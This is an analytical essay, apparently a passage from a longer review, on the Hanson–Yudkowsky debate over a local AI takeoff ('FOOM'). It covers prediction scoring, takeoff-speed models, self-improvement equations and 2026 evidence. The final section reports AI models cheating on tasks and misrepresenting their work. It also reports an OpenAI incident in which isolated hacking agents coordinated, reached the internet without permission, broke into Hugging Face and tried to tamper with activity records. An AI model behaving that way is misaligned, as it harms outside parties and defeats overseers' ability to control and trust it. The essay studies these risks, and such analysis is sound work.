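With *f* at 0.9, even a millionfold improvement makes the group only about ten times as productive, because it still has to wait for the other tenth. An AI that designs brilliant software but buys its chips and electricity from others would face this limit. To become far more productive than the rest of the world, it would have to do nearly everything itself. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might allow that, while Hanson saw no general tendency for production to become more local.

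### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games and became stronger than any person. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as support for his side. As he understood Hanson, centuries of accumulated human knowledge should have been hard to replace, but the program surpassed that knowledge in three days. He also understood Hanson's view to imply that a single laboratory should not have been able to get far ahead, because a strong AI would need many components from many developers, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.

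Hanson answered that one capable system built mainly on one simple tool was little evidence of how complex a broadly capable mind must be. He had made a related point about earlier Go programs. He wrote that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve one product, but that most value comes from many small innovations.

Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. Go has a few fixed rules, so a computer can easily give itself unlimited practice, but most real work is not like that. Even for StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, DeepMind started by training its program on human matches. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign itself, although Yudkowsky had mostly argued about self-improvement in 2008. Yudkowsky's example does show that a large body of human expertise can lose its value very quickly where practice is easy to generate.

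### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 a LessWrong user scored the predictions in the e-book that events had since tested, by asking which man's followers would have been less surprised. Hanson did slightly better.

Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, Lenat's attempt to build an AI from a huge database of hand-entered facts. Hanson had praised the project in 2008. Yudkowsky said it understood almost nothing about the world, and suggested replacing its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. In 2011 Hanson conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. The reviewer also credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI to arrive before brain emulation.

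Hanson's view of computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind roughly as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. From 2012 onwards, researchers made most of their progress by training neural networks on far more hardware, which broadly fits Hanson's remark about old methods.

Later AI development also favored Hanson on whether improvements would spread between systems. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each learned about apples would store the idea in different internal languages, so one AI's improvements would mostly not transfer to others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, and improvements to spread. Most leading AI systems now use versions of one design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with text, speech and images.

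Other readers disputed these scores. Several thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers usually train a new language model from scratch and can't simply transfer one model's knowledge to another. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine their knowledge, but generally only if both began training from the same starting point. This correction is fair for knowledge but matters less for methods, which are what a rival needs to catch up.

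One reader replied that researchers in 2008 could have got a long way with the computing power they had, given the following decade's papers. Another pointed out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Both points make Yudkowsky's mistake smaller. But small models remain much weaker than large ones, and nobody has used a 2008 desktop to run a mind that learns as well as a person does.

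Yudkowsky thinks reality turned out even further to his side than he had argued. He was surprised that such simple designs could handle many kinds of task, and that these systems improved so quickly with more computing power. He recalled that Hanson had expected each domain to need separate training. The reviewer searched the e-book for this part of the argument and found that Yudkowsky had predicted a capable AI would work across many domains, but found no clear prediction that its design would be simple.

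Yudkowsky also concluded that scaling up could bring fast gains well before any FOOM, without the recursive self-improvement he had once believed necessary. This weakens his 2008 position, because a project that depends on enormous amounts of hardware is expensive and hard to hide, and its competitors can buy hardware too. The "brain in a box in a basement" he described at Jane Street did not need such hardware. On the question of locality, then, the importance of computing power supports Hanson's view, even if the simplicity of the designs supports Yudkowsky's.

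People disagree over the scores partly because some of the original claims were vague. One reader compared the debate to astrology, saying that real forecasters don't leave others arguing afterwards about whether their forecasts came true. The criticism is fair for "a few insights", which could describe either the invention of the transformer or the thousands of engineering decisions that made it useful, but too harsh for the claims about Cyc and hardware, which were clear enough to be proved wrong.

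### Emulation, hand-coding and the dates

"Setting the Stage" favors brain emulation as the route to AI, and as of late 2026 that forecast looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems built in other ways hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems. Hanson could still be right about when emulation will arrive, because his range of two to six decades does not begin until 2028.

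Hanson was also too ready to accept older researchers' view that success by direct programming was many decades away, since systems this capable arrived in less than two decades. The statement he shared with Yudkowsky, that progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest success within the next few decades, holds up better because it was about the evidence at the time, and the methods that later worked had not yet produced much.

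Yudkowsky came closer to predicting how AI would be built, but today's systems are not hand-coded in the sense the two men meant. People write the program that trains a neural network, and the network acquires most of its abilities from data, in a form its makers cannot easily read. Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI whose builders understood it deeply enough to guarantee its goals. The training data consist largely of human writing, and in that respect developers did find a way to transfer what people have in their heads, as Hanson had said they must, though without scanning a brain.

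Taken literally, Hanson's estimate of under 1% applies to a kind of AI that nobody has built. It still makes sense if "hand-coded" means only "not copied from a brain", the contrast that mattered in 2008. No AI of this broader kind has yet jumped from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. That is only weak evidence for Hanson, because Yudkowsky also expected years of ordinary progress before an AI reached the critical point.

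## What takeoff research made of the question

Hanson gave a probability of under 1% to a scenario in which one AI gains power quickly, nobody sees it coming, and everyone else ends up far behind. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, the whole economy could speed up within months, or one company could pull ahead over several years in full view. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report has a section on local and distributed intelligence explosions, but most modelling since then has been about speed.

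### Bostrom's lead times and Hanson's reply

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

Bostrom argued separately that a takeoff will be local if it is shorter than the leading project's head start, because the leader will finish before anyone else begins. He expected head starts similar to the gaps of years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets, so he thought a singleton was likely unless the projects collaborated. This improves on the 2008 debate because it turns locality into a comparison of two lengths of time. A two-year takeoff would be local if the next project were five years behind. If the next project were only three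 days behind, even a two-week takeoff might not be local.

Hanson answered that Bostrom had not explained how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else put together. If better software helps people write better software, it also helps people outside the project. A project that keeps its improvements secret denies them to rivals, but it also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Hanson compared the scenario to one imagined by someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry will involve iron and coal, and so expects a lone blacksmith to build an industry and threaten the town with it.

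Hanson's question about relative growth is a good one, and a model of a single project's growth can't answer it. His view of AI itself has held up less well. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. Although he usually argued against sudden jumps, he found one easiest to believe with emulation, the route he had favoured in 2008. An emulation that almost works is nearly useless, so he could imagine a sudden gain when the first one worked properly.

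### Slow takeoff, measured by world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano first contrasted a breakthrough within a small group, which he called a fast takeoff, with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. This contrast still mixes speed with locality, but he also proposed a test based on economic growth that measures only speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

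A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in the record of world output. Hanson's own forecast would probably be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although Hanson expected the whole economy to take part. He had suggested that the economy could be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign of change, which leaves little room for a complete four-year doubling before then.

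Christiano's main argument was that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version. If a company could take over the world with an AI, another company could probably have spent half as much training a weaker one six months earlier and made enormous profits. This is close to Hanson's picture of many small improvements in a competitive market, but Christiano relied on what investors would do with powerful AI, while Hanson relied more on how earlier economic transitions had spread. Christiano also thought a dominant firm was more plausible than Hanson did. He later said that, with AI projects now costing billions, people were mostly asking whether a company worth $10 trillion could grow explosively to $300 trillion. He considered this a different dispute from the old one about a small group.

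Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in an exchange that opens with Yudkowsky's comments on the essay. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no four-year doubling along the way. One reason he gave was that regulation and slow adoption keep useful technology out of the economy. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he pointed out, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. The other was that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world.

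Christiano had anticipated the example of chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. That is a fair reply, and companies do now sell each partial improvement. Yudkowsky's complaint about output is also sound. Output depends on how widely people use a technology as well as how capable it is, so AI could improve gradually for years and still fail Christiano's test because the law kept it out of hospitals and building sites.

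Yudkowsky also referred to an "Eliezer-Hanson axis" in these comments, so the 2008 debate was plainly still on his mind.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson avoided the problem with output by measuring what AI could do rather than what people let it do. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to perform all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times more "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms. His model's median estimate was three years. That would give people considerable warning, but it could still be too quick for most laws and institutions to adapt.

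### How AI research could feed on itself

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that self-improvement has a threshold, but he could not say which side of it real AI research would fall on. Economists' models of research offer a way to estimate this. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of computing hardware, *C*, stays fixed. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI labour each unit of hardware supplies. Total research labour is then *L* = *CA*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard equation for progress:

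d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β).

Here δ is a constant for productivity. The exponent λ measures the return to research effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Replacing *L* with *CA* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress continues but slows down. The threshold is therefore λ/β = 1. This ratio is usually called *r*, though Ord uses that letter for something else.

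Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both sides of the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in the first case, and one and a half times as many in the second.

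| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, first case | Months taken | Papers needed, second case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Twice as many AIs write twice as many papers, so λ is 1 in both cases. The number of papers needed grows by a factor of 2^β each time efficiency doubles, which makes β about 1.58 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. The ratio *r* = λ/β is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second. After seven months, efficiency has doubled twice in the first case and seven times in the second. If the second pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, because *r* must fall as software approaches physical limits.

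Progress can be fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, they guessed that *r* was between about 1 and 4. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Those estimates come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill warn that the data are weak and call for experiments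 to replace them. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Hardware could also hold back progress, since researchers need it to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that extra research labour could make up for a shortage of hardware in their baseline model, but not in a model where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

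Ord also proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools that surround it, but he expects those to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Training a new frontier model can take three months or more. At that pace a year has at most four generations, and a weekend takeoff would have to happen within one of them. Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program of 2008 could have had a much shorter loop, so Ord's point counts against a FOOM from today's methods more than against the idea in general.

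### What the equation leaves out

The equation does not model competition between projects. *A* could describe one company's software or the whole world's, and *r* would mean the same thing either way. An estimate of *r* above 1 therefore supports Yudkowsky on acceleration but does not show that any one project would win.

Suppose we add a rival to the second case in the table. It has the same hardware, starts one month late and learns nothing from the leader. When the leader finishes its seventh doubling, it runs 128 AIs and the rival runs 16. If the rival can read the leader's papers as they appear, the two stay level. The equation is the same in both versions, but the result depends entirely on how much information leaks, which the equation leaves out. Ord thinks self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more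 likely. That is right if the follower has to rediscover everything for itself, but Hanson had always argued that it would not have to.

The 2008 debate influenced this work less than one might expect. Eth and Davidson trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They cite a 2013 post by Hanson about algorithms, but not his exchange with Yudkowsky.

### A small team with a new kind of AI

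Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, still defends something close to Yudkowsky's original scenario. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will plateau, and he expects the dangerous systems to come from a different kind of AI that works more like a human brain.

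Byrnes estimates that getting from an early version of such an AI to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of research. Ten people would need three years. Three thousand copies of the AI, each working at human speed, would need less than four days if the work could be divided perfectly, though research rarely can be.

An obvious objection is that such a powerful method would make so much money that somebody would have found it already. Byrnes accepts that valuable ideas seldom go unused for years, but he offers wheeled suitcases and the redesigned "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as exceptions. These examples show that a valuable idea can be missed for years, but they are weak evidence that this has happened in AI, where thousands of well-paid people are looking.

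Even so, this is the best current argument for a local takeoff, because a method that needs little hardware would remove the main advantage of large companies. But those companies could still copy the method, and they already have more researchers and far more computing power than any small team. The team would win only if it kept its method secret until the takeoff was over.

Hanson has continued to doubt all such scenarios. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for powerful systems to arrive without much warning, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. In Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he argued that history justifies a very low starting probability for FOOM. He said firms are already superintelligent in a sense and improve only slowly. This comparison is weaker than it sounds,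 because a firm cannot copy its best employees or make them think faster. His forecast of at least a century also looks far too long now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, but his view of locality does not depend on when AI arrives.

### Evidence from 2026

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026. Chan and colleagues conclude that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but are probably getting close.

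AI still does some of this work badly. Chan and colleagues note that models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to step in. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in a few hours or days. But AI has already found better solutions than experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations it is better than they are at predicting which research ideas will work.

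The failures suggest that GPT-6 could not have driven a rapid takeoff by itself. They are much weaker evidence about its successors, because a small improvement could take a model past a threshold. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001 new ones rather than 0.999. Both he and Hanson would expect failures like these from a model below the threshold.

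The year's most striking evidence on whether a takeoff would come with warning was an accident at OpenAI. The company had given about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI would hide its abilities until it could act without risk to itself. These agents were caught, so at least some systems misbehave visibly while people can still respond, but the attempted tampering makes it harder to assume that stronger systems will do the same. Chan and colleagues also warn that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing, since companies use new models internally before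 releasing them.

The evidence on locality comes from Anthropic's competitors, which are also automating their research. OpenAI reports using AI in nearly every part of the company, and Google reports using it for most coding, technical design and work on research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely downloadable models lag the best closed ones by only four months.

By Bostrom's comparison, a company with a four-month lead could finish alone only if the takeoff took less than four months. Chan and colleagues calculate a year and a half for a tenfold acceleration, which would give a close rival time to begin its own. But unreleased models could give a company a larger lead. The estimate also comes from a period when people still direct most of the research, whereas Yudkowsky expected one project to break away only after its AI could improve itself without them.
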